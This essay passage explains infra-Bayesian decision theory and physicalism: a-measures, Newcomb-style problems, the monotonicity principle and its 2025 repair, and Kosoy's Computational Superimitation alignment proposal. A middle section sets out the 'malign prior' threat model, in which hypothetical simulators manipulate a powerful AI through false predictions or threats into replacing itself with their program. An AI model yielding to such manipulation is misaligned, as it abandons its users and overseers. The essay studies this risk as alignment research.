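Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) points to two pieces of information the agent discards when it conditions each distribution separately. The first is the probability each distribution gave to the observation. If *p* is 2/3, the ball was certain not to be yellow, but if *p* is 0, the chance of that was only 1/3. After conditioning, the two distributions count equally. The second is what the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow.

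Kosoy and Appel keep both pieces by replacing each distribution with an a-measure, a pair (*m*, *b*). Here *m* is a scaled distribution, whose probabilities need not add up to one, and *b* is the expected payoff in the cases that the evidence has excluded. In the urn, *m* still gives red 1/3 and black *p* after the announcement, without rescaling. Both bets would have paid $1 on yellow, so *b* is 2/3 − *p*. "Black or yellow" is now worth *p* + (2/3 − *p*), or 2/3. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *p*), which is again 1/3 in the worst case.

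| Guaranteed value | "Black or yellow" | "Red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", conditioning every distribution | 0 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", with a-measures | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With scaling but no *b*, the agent would still switch from its original choice, because "black or yellow" would be worth *p*, which may be 0.

Diffractor and Vanessa isolate the role of *b* with a fair coin, so that heads has the same probability in both of their environments. The agent sees how the coin landed, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. In COPY, the reward is 1 for naming the right side and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent always gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0. An agent that always says "tails" can expect at least 0.5 in either environment, while one that always names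 the right side can expect only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. But once the coin has landed heads, either answer could earn 1 or 0 depending on the environment, so an agent that ignores the tails branch has no reason to stick to its plan of saying "tails". If it remembers that the tails branch was worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, it will say "tails" as planned.

One commenter didn't see why the agent's earlier self should win this disagreement. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same of Bayesians, since priors are subjective and it isn't obvious why people should stick to their old ones. Her update rule describes what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions. Regret bounds also measure performance from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to achieve a good bound should remain consistent with it. This is a good answer for someone designing a learner, but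 less satisfying for someone who has just heard that the ball isn't yellow and wants to know what to believe.

The new rule also makes the update depend on the agent's payoffs. If yellow pays nothing, so that the bets are simply on black and on red, then *b* is zero and the agent prefers red both before and after the announcement. Two agents with the same initial beliefs about the urn can therefore hear the same announcement and rightly bet on different colors, because they would have gained different amounts if the ball had been yellow.

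### What was already known

Imprecise probability, the study of beliefs too vague to represent with a single probability distribution, was an established field by 2020. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists uses in statistics, philosophy, psychology and economics. The problem with conditioning was also already known. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* treats the agent's choice as a game in which a bookmaker first picks a distribution from the set. The equilibrium leads to a worst-case rule like Murphy's, but conditioning on new information isn't always the agent's best response.

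Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993, as Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP. They described beliefs as rankings of policies and did not have a-measures or the second formulation described below. Kosoy credits herself and Appel with developing the mathematical language for the rule, combining it with reinforcement learning (the branch of AI about agents that learn to act from rewards) and regret bounds, and applying it to problems with predictors.

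According to adamShimi, the two of them discovered the standard books on imprecise probability only after they had finished most of the research. Kosoy recalled having at most a vague idea of the field when she began. The overlap makes the theory somewhat less novel, but it is mildly reassuring that economists with different aims had arrived at the same rule.

### Infradistributions

An infradistribution is a convex set of a-measures that meets a few further conditions. Let *f* assign a payoff between 0 and 1 to every outcome, and write *m*(*f*) for the payoffs added up with the weights in *m*. The value of *f* under the infradistribution *H* is then

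E_H(*f*) = the lowest value of *m*(*f*) + *b* over all pairs (*m*, *b*) in *H*.

Two different sets may give the same value for every *f*. No bet could reveal a difference between them, so infra-Bayesianism counts them as the same belief. It does this by adding to each set every pair that never changes the lowest value, which leaves exactly one maximal set for each pattern of behavior. Some of the added pairs, called sa-measures, contain negative weights offset by a large enough *b*. They help with proofs and never determine a decision.

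The remaining conditions are mostly technical. For example, the set must be closed, and its values must change smoothly with the payoffs. Normalization, which replaces the rule that probabilities add up to one, requires a payoff of 0 everywhere to have the value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere to have the value 1.

An infradistribution can also be described by the function *h* that takes each *f* to its value, which Kosoy finds more elegant than describing it as a set. For an ordinary probability distribution, *h* is linear, so the value of a mixture of two bets is the average of their values. For an infradistribution, *h* must be monotone, meaning that higher payoffs never lower the value, and concave, meaning that a mixture is worth at least the average of its parts. Kosoy and Appel prove that suitable sets and such functions correspond one-to-one, an example of Legendre–Fenchel duality.

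For the urn, the function is

*h*(*f*) = 1/3 *f*(red) + 2/3 min(*f*(black), *f*(yellow)),

because Murphy will make all the doubtful balls whichever color pays less. A $1 bet on black is worth nothing, and so is a $1 bet on yellow. But half of each, which pays 50 cents on either color, is worth a third of a dollar. Concavity in this case is simply the benefit of hedging.

The update rule also takes a compact form in this language. Let *g* be the payoffs in the excluded cases, and write *h*(*f*, *g*) for the value of receiving *f* in the cases that remain and *g* in the others. The updated function is

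*h*′(*f*) = [*h*(*f*, *g*) − *h*(0, *g*)] / [*h*(1, *g*) − *h*(0, *g*)].

If *h* is linear, *g* cancels out and Bayes' rule remains, so Bayesians never needed to keep track of *g*. In the urn, however, the update depends heavily on it. If yellow would have paid $1, the updated belief becomes an ordinary distribution with probability 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent bets as though it were certain that the ball is red. An updated infradistribution is therefore a guide to action that makes sense only together with the payoffs that went into it, and a poor guide to what the agent thinks is in the urn.

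The denominator in the formula measures how much the agent's choices can still affect its guaranteed payoff. When it is zero, the update fails, much as Bayes' rule fails after an event that had probability zero. An agent with several hypotheses reweights each one by this quantity, where a Bayesian would use the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. The agent therefore drops any hypothesis under which its choices no longer matter and shifts weight to those under which they do.

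### Newcomb's problem

The theory was also meant to handle environments that contain a predictor of the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, an infallible predictor called Omega offers the agent two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action can cause, recommends taking both boxes, because Omega has already filled them and taking both adds $1,000 whatever the other box holds. An agent that follows this advice gets only $1,000, while an agent that takes just the other box gets $1,000,000.

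An ordinary hypothesis in reinforcement learning describes how the environment reacts to actions, but it can't express that Omega already knows what the agent will do. Kosoy and Appel therefore define a set containing one environment for each prediction Omega might have made. This set alone doesn't lead the agent to take only one box. That box might be empty, while taking both guarantees at least $1,000, so an agent following the maximin rule would take both.

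The authors then add a rule that an agent who proves Omega wrong enters "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so it never picks one in which Omega's prediction is wrong. The agent can therefore plan as if the prediction will match its choice, and it takes one box. Because Omega is in fact never wrong, nothing the agent observes can contradict the assumption that a wrong prediction leads to Nirvana.

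Kosoy told AXRP that she first introduced the promise of infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found a more natural version. If a hypothesis makes an event impossible, the set of distributions over what follows that event is empty, and by mathematical convention the minimum over an empty set is infinity. A worst-case planner therefore represents an impossible event as one with infinite reward.

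The infinite reward for proving Omega wrong forces the theory to allow only deterministic policies. If the agent could toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, it would have some chance of proving Omega wrong whatever Omega had predicted. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so tossing the coin would look like the perfect plan. An agent that wants a random choice must instead use a coin in the environment. Diffractor and Vanessa consider this more realistic, since a real coin may be biased or visible to Omega.

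Evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world, also recommends taking one box. But it differs from infra-Bayesianism in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect $499,950 ($500,000 − $50), and one that would refuse can expect nothing. Yet after the agent sees heads, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend keeping the $100. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because *b* still includes the $500,000 that its willingness to pay was worth in the tails branch.

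Researchers at MIRI had wanted updateless decision theory to produce this pattern of choices. In that theory, an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before seeing any evidence. Kosoy said nobody had fully formalized the theory before infra-Bayesianism. She first claimed to have solved "all the paradoxes" of this kind, then narrowed the claim to at least a very large class of them.

The caution was necessary because the theory struggles with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into the boxes. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Murphy can choose an environment in which Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both, and so leaves the large box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove Omega wrong and reach Nirvana. Its guaranteed payoff is $1,000 whatever it would have done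 with a full box, so it has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn a million.

The missing condition, called pseudocausality, requires that an outcome never depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Kosoy suggested treating it as a test of whether a decision problem is fair, since someone can always invent a problem that punishes one particular kind of agent. But Omega in this version responds to what the agent would do, exactly as in the original, and not to what kind of agent it is, so the failure looks more like a limit of the method than an unfairness in the problem.

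Making the predictor fallible doesn't always help. In a reply to a reader, Appel considered a traveler stranded in the desert and a driver who will rescue the traveler only if the driver expects to be paid in town. The driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. Death is worth 0, survival 0.4 after paying and 0.5 without paying, so a traveler who would pay can expect 0.396 and one who would refuse only 0.005. If Nirvana is worth 100, the maximin values equal these expected values. If it is worth only 1, as in a variant that fits learning theory better, they become 0.01 and 0.005. The traveler still pays, but the margin is so small that a slight change to the problem could reverse the decision. Appel's alternative was to specify directly which histories might follow each policy. That covers more problems but makes it harder to find a practical algorithm.

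### Is maximin too pessimistic?

People don't usually choose plans by how they turn out in the worst case. One commenter said that he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but that he didn't choose his policies for that possibility. Another worried that an agent that understood everything except one kind of particle might blow up the laboratory studying it, because it suspected that any badly secured computer processing data about the particle was now running a hostile superintelligence.

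Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent would learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. Kosoy wrote that the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

The arithmetic supports her up to a point. Suppose that the agent gives 95% to a hypothesis on which life goes on as normal and 5% to one on which a meteor may kill it whatever it does. The meteor hypothesis lowers the score of every policy equally, so the agent ignores it. Matters become less simple when precautions could help. A reader imagined a hypothesis on which Murphy can do more harm the more energy is available, so that burning energy makes the agent safer. If *q* is the probability that things are normal, the agent behaves normally as long as

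*q* × (loss from burning energy in the normal case) > (1 − *q*) × (gain from burning it in the hostile case).

With *q* at 95%, the agent would burn something only if the gain were more than nineteen times the loss. An ordinary Bayesian who took the same danger seriously would make the same kind of calculation.

This defense depends on the choice of hypotheses. Within a single credal set, the agent plans for the worst distribution, so one very bad distribution can determine its decision even if no sensible person would take it seriously. The agent avoids this only if its prior also contains narrower sets that exclude that distribution and are still true. In an example from the posts, an agent that suspects the odd bits are slightly more likely to be 1s can bet on them occasionally and stop if it keeps losing. It gains if the suspicion is right and loses little if the bits are unpredictable.

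Another reader noticed that Newcomb's problem does not require pessimism. An optimistic agent, which assumes the best environment, also takes one box if it treats a wrong prediction as infinitely bad. Kosoy agreed but replied that only worst-case reasoning yields guarantees, because an agent that assumes the best environment in a set has no assurance about how it will do in the others. She also mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express virtually any guarantee about a policy.

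She later considered a compromise known as the Hurwicz rule, in which an agent gives weight *t* to the worst case and 1 − *t* to the best. This rule is equivalent to maximin over a different set of distributions. One can find the distribution in the original set that is best for the action the Hurwicz rule recommends, then mix every distribution in the set with that one, in the proportions *t* and 1 − *t*. Maximin applied to the new set recommends the same action. But the new set depends on the agent's utility function, and complicated preferences may lead to strange hypotheses.

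These replies show that maximin is flexible, but they don't show that a rational agent has to use it. Bayesian decision theory has stronger support, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must act as if it were maximizing expected utility. Kosoy has suggested that learnability could play a similar role for maximin. She requires that, for certain natural classes of hypotheses, a patient agent can do nearly as well, by the decision rule's own standard, as if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. Maximin and the Hurwicz compromises satisfy this requirement. Rules that rate a situation more highly the more possibilities it leaves open also satisfy it, but she considers them uninteresting because they treat nature as a partner. Adding together two maximin rules with different rewards generally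 produces a rule that does not satisfy it.

Kosoy left it as an open problem whether any other continuous rule passes. If none does, anyone who wants an agent to learn without assuming a favorable environment will have to use maximin or a related Hurwicz rule.

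## 2021 to 2025: Infra-Bayesian physicalism, its open problem and the proposed repair

The infra-Bayesian agent of 2020 describes the world from its own point of view, through rules about which observations follow which actions. In November 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed hypotheses that describe the whole universe, including the agent. Their post, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, explains how such an agent can locate itself by finding where its own program runs. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.

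Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to solve naturalized induction, MIRI's name for the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. In the usual model, which Kosoy and Appel call Cartesian, the agent and environment are separate and only exchange actions and observations. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't ask how it came to exist. The answers people have found to that question are useful. The theory of evolution, for example, explains why humans exist and also predicts that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria.

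### Bridge rules and the towel

The laws of physics describe particles and fields, but a Cartesian agent has to predict the pixels of its camera. Its hypothesis must therefore also include bridge rules, which locate the agent in the universe, translate the state of the fields into pixels, and translate the agent's commands into physical events. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take longer to write down than the laws. That would undermine the reason for preferring simple hypotheses, because the true hypothesis isn't simple for the agent.

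In an interview with Filan (2022), Kosoy illustrated the problem with the example of a towel thrown over the agent's camera, which turns every pixel black. The agent has to consider that ordinary physics might hold only while some pixel is lit, and that otherwise the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes another value. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis because it makes the laws of nature depend on one particular camera. But "all pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of the agent's observations. If the extra clause adds ten bits to the description, the strange hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the normal one. Observations made before the towel lands can't reduce that relative weight, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then.

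Kosoy and Appel argue that long bridge rules matter even though Solomonoff's method can learn them after a limited number of mistakes. Practical algorithms may learn much more slowly with each extra bit, as in the password game, where the learning time doubles with every digit. They also point out that once the agent has eliminated the hopeless hypotheses, the few that remain may agree almost all the time. The agent then has little evidence to tell them apart, and even a single rare mistake can matter.

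### The malign prior

Someone might cause such a mistake deliberately. Paul Christiano had argued that Solomonoff's prior is "malign", and Kosoy and Appel take the danger seriously. A superintelligence in another, hypothetical universe might want to influence ours. It could simulate the surroundings of a powerful AI on Earth and record the AI's observations somewhere that is easy to specify in its own physics, such as the spins of certain electrons.

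The AI on Earth then has two explanations for what it sees. It may be a machine on Earth, which requires long bridge rules, or it may be inside the simulation, where the bridge rules are short. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, the prior makes it 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. As long as the simulation is accurate, no observation counts against the second explanation.

The simulators can now choose when to depart from reality. They might lead the AI to expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program they designed, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI would find out that the prediction was false only after replacing itself. Threats are even safer for the simulators, because an AI that always obeys never learns what would have happened if it had refused.

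Kosoy told Filan that the scenario sounds absurd but becomes more convincing the more one thinks about it. She and Appel acknowledge that it depends on the AI being able to work out in some detail what hypothetical beings want. It also depends on the AI weighing hypotheses by the length of their description from its own viewpoint, a condition that physicalism is an attempt to remove.

### Which programs the universe runs

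A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state *x* and a list *y* of the outputs of all programs. The physical state is the whole history of the universe, described in whatever terms suit the hypothesis. The agent needs beliefs about program outputs because it can't calculate them all. For instance, it may not know whether 13872901381 is prime. (Some programs never finish, but the list can give them an arbitrary output, since nothing will contradict it.) The two parts depend on each other. If a laptop runs a program and shows the result, the number on the screen is part of *x* and has to match the output in *y*.

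The central idea is that the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. In a toy example, the universe is a single lamp, and a program outputs 0 or 1. The agent has no idea which output is right, but it knows how likely the lamp is to be lit for each output.

| | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
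| Lamp lit | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Lamp dark | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The last column adds up to 30%. For that share of the probability, the lamp behaves the same way whatever the program outputs, so the universe may not be running it. For the other 70%, the lamp's behavior reveals the output, so something must have computed it. This 70% is the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how little they overlap. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two possible outputs, the highest probability that the program isn't running is always one minus this distance.

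With more programs, the universe may reveal some outputs and not others. The bridge transform, the main construction of the theory, therefore adds to *x* and *y* the set α of all lists that the physical universe does not distinguish. If every list in α gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, then the universe has computed 7 × 9. If the lists disagree, with some giving 16 and others 42, then nobody has ever worked out the product, typed it into a calculator or laid out objects in seven rows of nine.

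The transform turns a belief Θ about pairs (*y*, *x*) into a belief about triples (*y*, α, *x*). Like the 2020 theory, it works with scaled distributions whose total may be less than one. A scaled distribution θ over triples belongs to the transformed belief if it meets two conditions:

- The list *y* is always a member of α.
- Suppose one replaces each *y* by another list according to any fixed rule, discards the cases where the new list is not in α, and then ignores α. What remains must be a distribution that Θ allows.

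The second condition produces the 30% in the lamp universe. Suppose θ gives some weight to "the lamp is lit and the program isn't running". In those cases α contains both outputs, so one can replace the output with 0 in all of them. But Θ gives a lit lamp at most 20% when the output is 0, so the weight can't exceed 20%. Replacing the output with 1 limits the weight of "dark and not running" to 10% in the same way.

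The construction doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. When a reader asked whether a Bayesian version was possible, Kosoy replied that more or less every program would then count as running all the time. An agent can sensibly ask whether the physical world depends on a program's output only if it is uncertain about that output and has no probability for it. It can't ask this about 2 + 2, because all its beliefs already assume the answer.

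Averaging hypotheses before applying the transform also destroys information. Suppose that under one hypothesis the lamp always shows the program's output, and under another it always shows the opposite. The program is certainly running under both. But if the agent first averages the two with equal weight, the lamp is lit with probability one half whatever the output is, and the program seems to have no influence. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then average the results.

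### How the agent finds itself

The agent is a program that takes the history of past observations and actions as input and returns the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will enter a red room, the agent compares the case where its program responds to the red room by raising the left hand with the case where it responds by raising the right. If the universe would look different in the two cases, then the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as input, which is all that seeing a red room means in this theory. The agent can therefore use its own source code instead of a separate bridge rule.

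The towel is no longer a problem. For a black camera to change the fine-structure constant, the laws of physics would have to contain a description of the camera, which would make them very long. The agent's existence also becomes evidence. A hypothesis under which the agent's program never runs has no effect on its decisions, because the agent's choices make no difference there. A hypothesis under which the program runs with every possible input usually has no effect either, because everything happens whatever the agent does.

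The theory does not count copies, so a universe that runs the agent's program ten times with the same input is no more likely, from the agent's point of view, than one that runs it once. Some philosophers hold the opposite. Kosoy defended her position by asking what counts as a copy. Two servers in separate rooms seem to be two copies, but it is much less clear whether a single machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors is one copy or two.

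To make a decision, the agent applies the maximin rule. When it evaluates a policy, it keeps only the cases in which its program behaves as that policy prescribes. (The article uses losses instead of rewards, which makes no difference to the decisions.)

The definition needs an exception for memory, because someone could run the agent's program with invented memories. If the policy also covered that case, the agent could never trust its past or learn from it. The policy therefore applies only to histories whose earlier steps the universe also ran, with the actions the agent would have taken. Sleep doesn't violate this condition, because the sequence of inputs continues afterwards. Similarly, the computer the agent uses for calculations must have returned correct results so far. Kosoy and Appel called this definition tentative because they had only one result in its favor.

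"Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" proves no loss bounds for physicalist agents. It does prove that the theory agrees with the ordinary one when there is a clean boundary between agent and environment and nothing outside that boundary simulates the agent. The two theories can disagree in Newcomb-like problems. If Omega predicts a selfish agent by simulating it, the agent treats losses inside the simulation as its own. The paper considers this an artifact and leaves it for later work.

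Kosoy sketched to Filan what a simple bound might look like. If the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, without losing anything by running it, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. But this bound would not cover the traps in her 2018 agenda, where the experiment itself does the damage.

The malign prior becomes much less of a problem, because the true hypothesis is no longer penalized for long bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel say that attacks remain possible, but that the simulation hypothesis should not be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. Kosoy hoped for a stronger result, modeled on Robert Aumann's theorem that two people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. She conjectured that, because physicalist agents in the same universe don't favor their own viewpoints, an AI should not conclude that it is in a simulation if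 its user, with the same evidence, would not.

It is also uncertain whether designers would have to build physicalism into an agent. AIXI could not discover it, because the theory refers to the agent's source code and AIXI's would be infinitely long. A Cartesian agent with access to a computer might discover it by running a short version of itself and using that to define a physicalist hypothesis. In that case, physicalism would be needed mainly to understand what advanced agents would believe. Kosoy considered that important enough, since their beliefs could be very different from those a Cartesian analysis predicts.

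### Values over computations

A physicalist agent's values depend on which programs the universe runs and on what those programs output. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its own program with a nice bath as the input. To make an agent that wants diamonds, a designer would pick a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. The agent would then want the universe to run the computations that make up a diamond-rich world according to that theory.

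Kosoy and Appel chose this odd way to define a preference for diamonds because each hypothesis may describe the physical state in different terms. An agent with values about the state itself would again need bridge rules, this time to translate quantum fields into diamonds, and these would leave the same openings for malign simulators.

As a result, the agent can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Filan proposed two worlds: a quantum universe containing a computer that simulates classical physics, and a classical universe containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent would have to value them about equally. She said one could find this objectionable, or be relieved not to have to puzzle over whether people in a simulation are real. Accepting this for the sake of a cleaner theory is a large commitment for someone who cares whether a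 friend is a person or a recording.

However, infra-Bayesian physicalism makes alignment easier to define. A Cartesian agent's values are ultimately about its own observations and actions, so it is hard to say what it means for a robot and a person with different senses to want the same thing. Physicalist agents all have values over the same domain, and two of them are aligned if they have the same loss function.

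### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, an agent could not place negative value on a computation being run. Its authors had not wanted this constraint, which they called the monotonicity principle.

It follows from the way the bridge transform treats missing information. In the lamp universe, the program runs with a probability of at least 70%, and the probability could be as high as 100%, because the lamp might consist of smaller parts that the hypothesis leaves out, and those parts might be running the program. The agent can never be certain that it has the most detailed possible description of the universe, so it can become sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy's example was that something beneath quantum fields might encode great numbers of suffering people.

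The maximin rule turns this uncertainty into a constraint on values. If an agent wants the program to run, it plans for the worst case, which is 70%, and it can try to raise that figure. If an agent wants the program not to run, the worst case is 100% whatever it does, so its dislike has no effect on its choices.

Kosoy explained the consequences to a puzzled reader with two programs. One is the agent deciding what to do after it sees a red room, and the other is the agent deciding after it sees a green room. If *L* is the agent's loss, then

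*L*(neither) ≥ *L*(red only) ≥ *L*(both), and *L*(neither) ≥ *L*(green only) ≥ *L*(both).

The agent may prefer the red room to the green or the reverse, but it must rank seeing neither room as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best, even if the green room is a torture chamber. A selfish agent must therefore consider nothing worse than death and can never regard an extra copy of itself as bad. An agent with wider concerns must consider the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome and can never object to the creation of another, separate world, however miserable.

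The reader asked how this could describe humans, who easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know." The article had offered four possibilities, starting with the most plausible.

1. The principle is right for perfect physicalists, but humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no reason to make them so.
2. The theory is wrong. One could escape the principle by keeping only those parts of the transformed belief in which as few programs run as possible, but the authors expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.
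3. Nobody has experience of their own death, so an agent always gives some probability to an afterlife. A person who prefers death to torture may really be expecting something better afterwards.
4. The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

The third suggestion preserves the mathematics by treating a preference as a belief. It implies that a convinced atheist who refuses to live in agony is secretly a believer. The first suggestion is more reasonable, but if humans are not physicalists, an AI that learns human values needs a theory of non-physicalist agents, which the article didn't provide.

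Kosoy and Appel also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that had learned its user's values, apart from the forbidden negative ones, would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something worse, but they argued that something else must already have gone terribly wrong for it to face that choice. This argument is weak, because people would especially want the AI to choose well in that situation. The AI might also create several separate worlds and ignore the bad ones. Kosoy and Appel saw little incentive for this, except that an AI serving both Alice and Bob could make a world for each, and Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

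About a year later, Kosoy reviewed the article and called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew of still required accepting something philosophically strange. But physicalism remained her best guess about naturalized induction.

### The repair

Kosoy proposed a repair in a short, dense note on the forum. Her husband, Marcus Ogren, developed it into a full article with definitions and proofs, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The article appeared on April 2, 2025, and credits her with all of the mathematics.

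The new version starts from beliefs about *y* and α and places fewer conditions on them. As before, *y* must belong to α. If the agent considers it possible that the universe fails to distinguish several lists, it must also allow that any of them could be the true one. In Ogren's example, the agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something has computed 7 × 9. The old theory satisfied this condition too, but it also required the agent to allow that more programs might be running than the evidence showed.

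A "conservative" bridge transform derives such beliefs from a theory of physics. It takes the old transformed belief and keeps only the cases in which the universe reveals as little as possible, along with whatever else the new condition requires. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The program in the lamp universe now runs with a probability of exactly 70%, and an agent that dislikes the program has a reason to choose a different lamp.

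This is essentially the workaround that Kosoy and Appel had mentioned in 2021, and it has the kind of drawback they expected. In the original theory, learning more about the world could only narrow the agent's belief about which programs are running. Ogren gives a counterexample showing that this is not true in the new theory. In the example, the universe can look only one way, and a program has two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about the output is certain that the program is not running, because nothing in the universe depends on it. If the agent then learns the output, it becomes certain that the program is running, so the new information reverses its belief instead of narrowing it.

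The failure matters because infra-Bayesian guarantees cover everything in a set, so an agent that is safe on a broad hypothesis should also be safe on any narrower one inside it. With the conservative transform, an agent that wants the program not to run would expect no loss while it knew nothing and a large loss once it knew more. Ogren reports the counterexample in a footnote and treats the repair as a clear improvement. The repair fixes the theory of values, but nobody has shown that it leaves the theory of learning intact.

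Kosoy's note kept part of the old principle because she still thought that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, which limits the guarantees one can hope for. An agent can now care about something it may never be able to verify.

The repair also allows many ways to define a selfish agent's loss. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had defined it as the loss of the agent's best-off copy, which fits the monotonicity principle but ignores the suffering of all the other copies. The new theory can also account for "mindcrime", the harm an AI might do to minds that it simulates while thinking. An agent that can dislike a computation has a reason to estimate how a person would feel without simulating the person in detail. Ogren warns that this aversion could interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might have to ignore what happens on one trusted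 computer.

According to Ogren, the largest remaining gap is the connection to learning theory. In 2025, physicalism still had no suitable definition of regret and no regret bounds. In another forum note, Kosoy proposed the narrower goal of learning the outputs of programs. Traps make it impossible in general to learn which physical universe one is in, but an agent with enough computing power could learn what programs output, provided that running them has no side effects.

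### A test on quantum mechanics

The 2021 article described universes with definite states, whereas the real universe is quantum. In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of each result of measuring a quantity such as position or momentum. It gives no joint probabilities for quantities that nobody can measure together. Physicists and philosophers have disagreed for a century about what this means. In the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement makes the quantum state collapse to a single result. In the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse, and every result occurs in some branch of the universe.

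Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she had a sketch of a solution. In it, each measurable quantity has a value, with probabilities given by the Born rule, and the hypothesis places no constraints on the correlations between these values. Infra-Bayesianism suits this approach because it does not require a single joint distribution. In the worst case for a monotonic agent, the universe runs as few computations as the Born rule permits. Kosoy compared this to a lazy universe, and expected that outside strange experiments there would be only one world, with one copy of each observer.

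Gergely Szűcs worked out the details in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and found that this expectation was wrong. His toy universe contains an environment and an agent with a memory tape, which together follow ordinary quantum laws without collapse. The agent treats its own policy as unknown. Szűcs applied the bridge transform and asked which versions of the agent, with which records on the tape, the universe runs.

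Szűcs tested two exact claims and found counterexamples to both. The probability that no version of the agent sees a given history is not always the Copenhagen probability, and the universe sometimes runs several versions that have seen different things. He therefore classifies the result as a form of many-worlds, though both claims may become true in the limit of very many possible actions. He did prove an approximate agreement. If the Born rule makes an event very unlikely, the highest probability that no version of the agent experiences it is close to one, and if the event is almost certain, that probability is close to zero.

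Decisions follow the same pattern. A policy's expected loss may differ between the two interpretations, and an early step with lasting effects can make the difference permanent. For the best policies, the difference becomes negligible in the long run if the agent can get from any situation to any other and so cannot be trapped.

The theory also has the peculiar result that an agent can be more certain to exist partway through a history than in any continuation of that history, as though some branches vanished. Szűcs assumes the Born rule at the start, so the theory doesn't explain where quantum probabilities come from. It does offer a rule for which branches exist and a way to make decisions about branches that one will never observe.

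Kosoy regards this as a milestone, since she had not been sure the approach would work at all. It is the most demanding test of physicalism so far, and the theory passed it in an approximate form. But Szűcs used the original bridge transform, and Kosoy has said that someone needs to recheck the results for the non-monotonic version.

### From PreDCA to Computational Superimitation

Physicalism also led Kosoy to an alignment proposal, which likewise began as a forum note. She introduced it in 2022 as PreDCA, renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and now calls it Computational Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as a hypothetical protocol for an AI that reliably learns its user's values and acts on them.

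The original name stood for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI first searches its model of the universe for its precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from running by acting differently. It then has to identify its user among them. Finally, it works out what the user wants and chooses the policy that best achieves it. The AI finds the user the same way it finds itself, by looking for a program that the universe runs, so nobody has to write down the user's values or point a camera at the user.

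Inferring what someone wants from what they do is notoriously difficult. Any behavior at all is perfect for a person whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that behavior alone therefore can't reveal a person's goals. Kosoy disagrees. Her approach gives preference to goals that are simple and that the person pursues unusually well. The 2021 article already contained a measure of this kind, which defines the intelligence of an agent with program *G* as

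*g* = −log Pr(a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as *G*).

An agent that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has an intelligence of 10, using logarithms to base 2. The figure depends on the goal used to judge the policies. A chess player's moves look brilliant if the goal is to win, but no better than chance if the goal is to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern. The goal of making exactly those moves would give an even higher figure, but it is penalized for its long description.

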